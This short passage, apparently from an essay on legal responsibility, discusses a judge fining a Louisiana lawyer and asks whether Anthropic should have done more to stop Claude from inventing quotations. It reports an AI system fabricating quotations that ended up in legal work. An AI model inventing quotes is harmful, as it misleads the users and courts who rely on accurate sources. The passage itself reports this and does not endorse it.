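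Responsibility can also be shared. The fine Edwards imposed on the Louisiana lawyer leaves open whether Anthropic should have done more to stop Claude from inventing quotations, since nobody had asked him to consider that.
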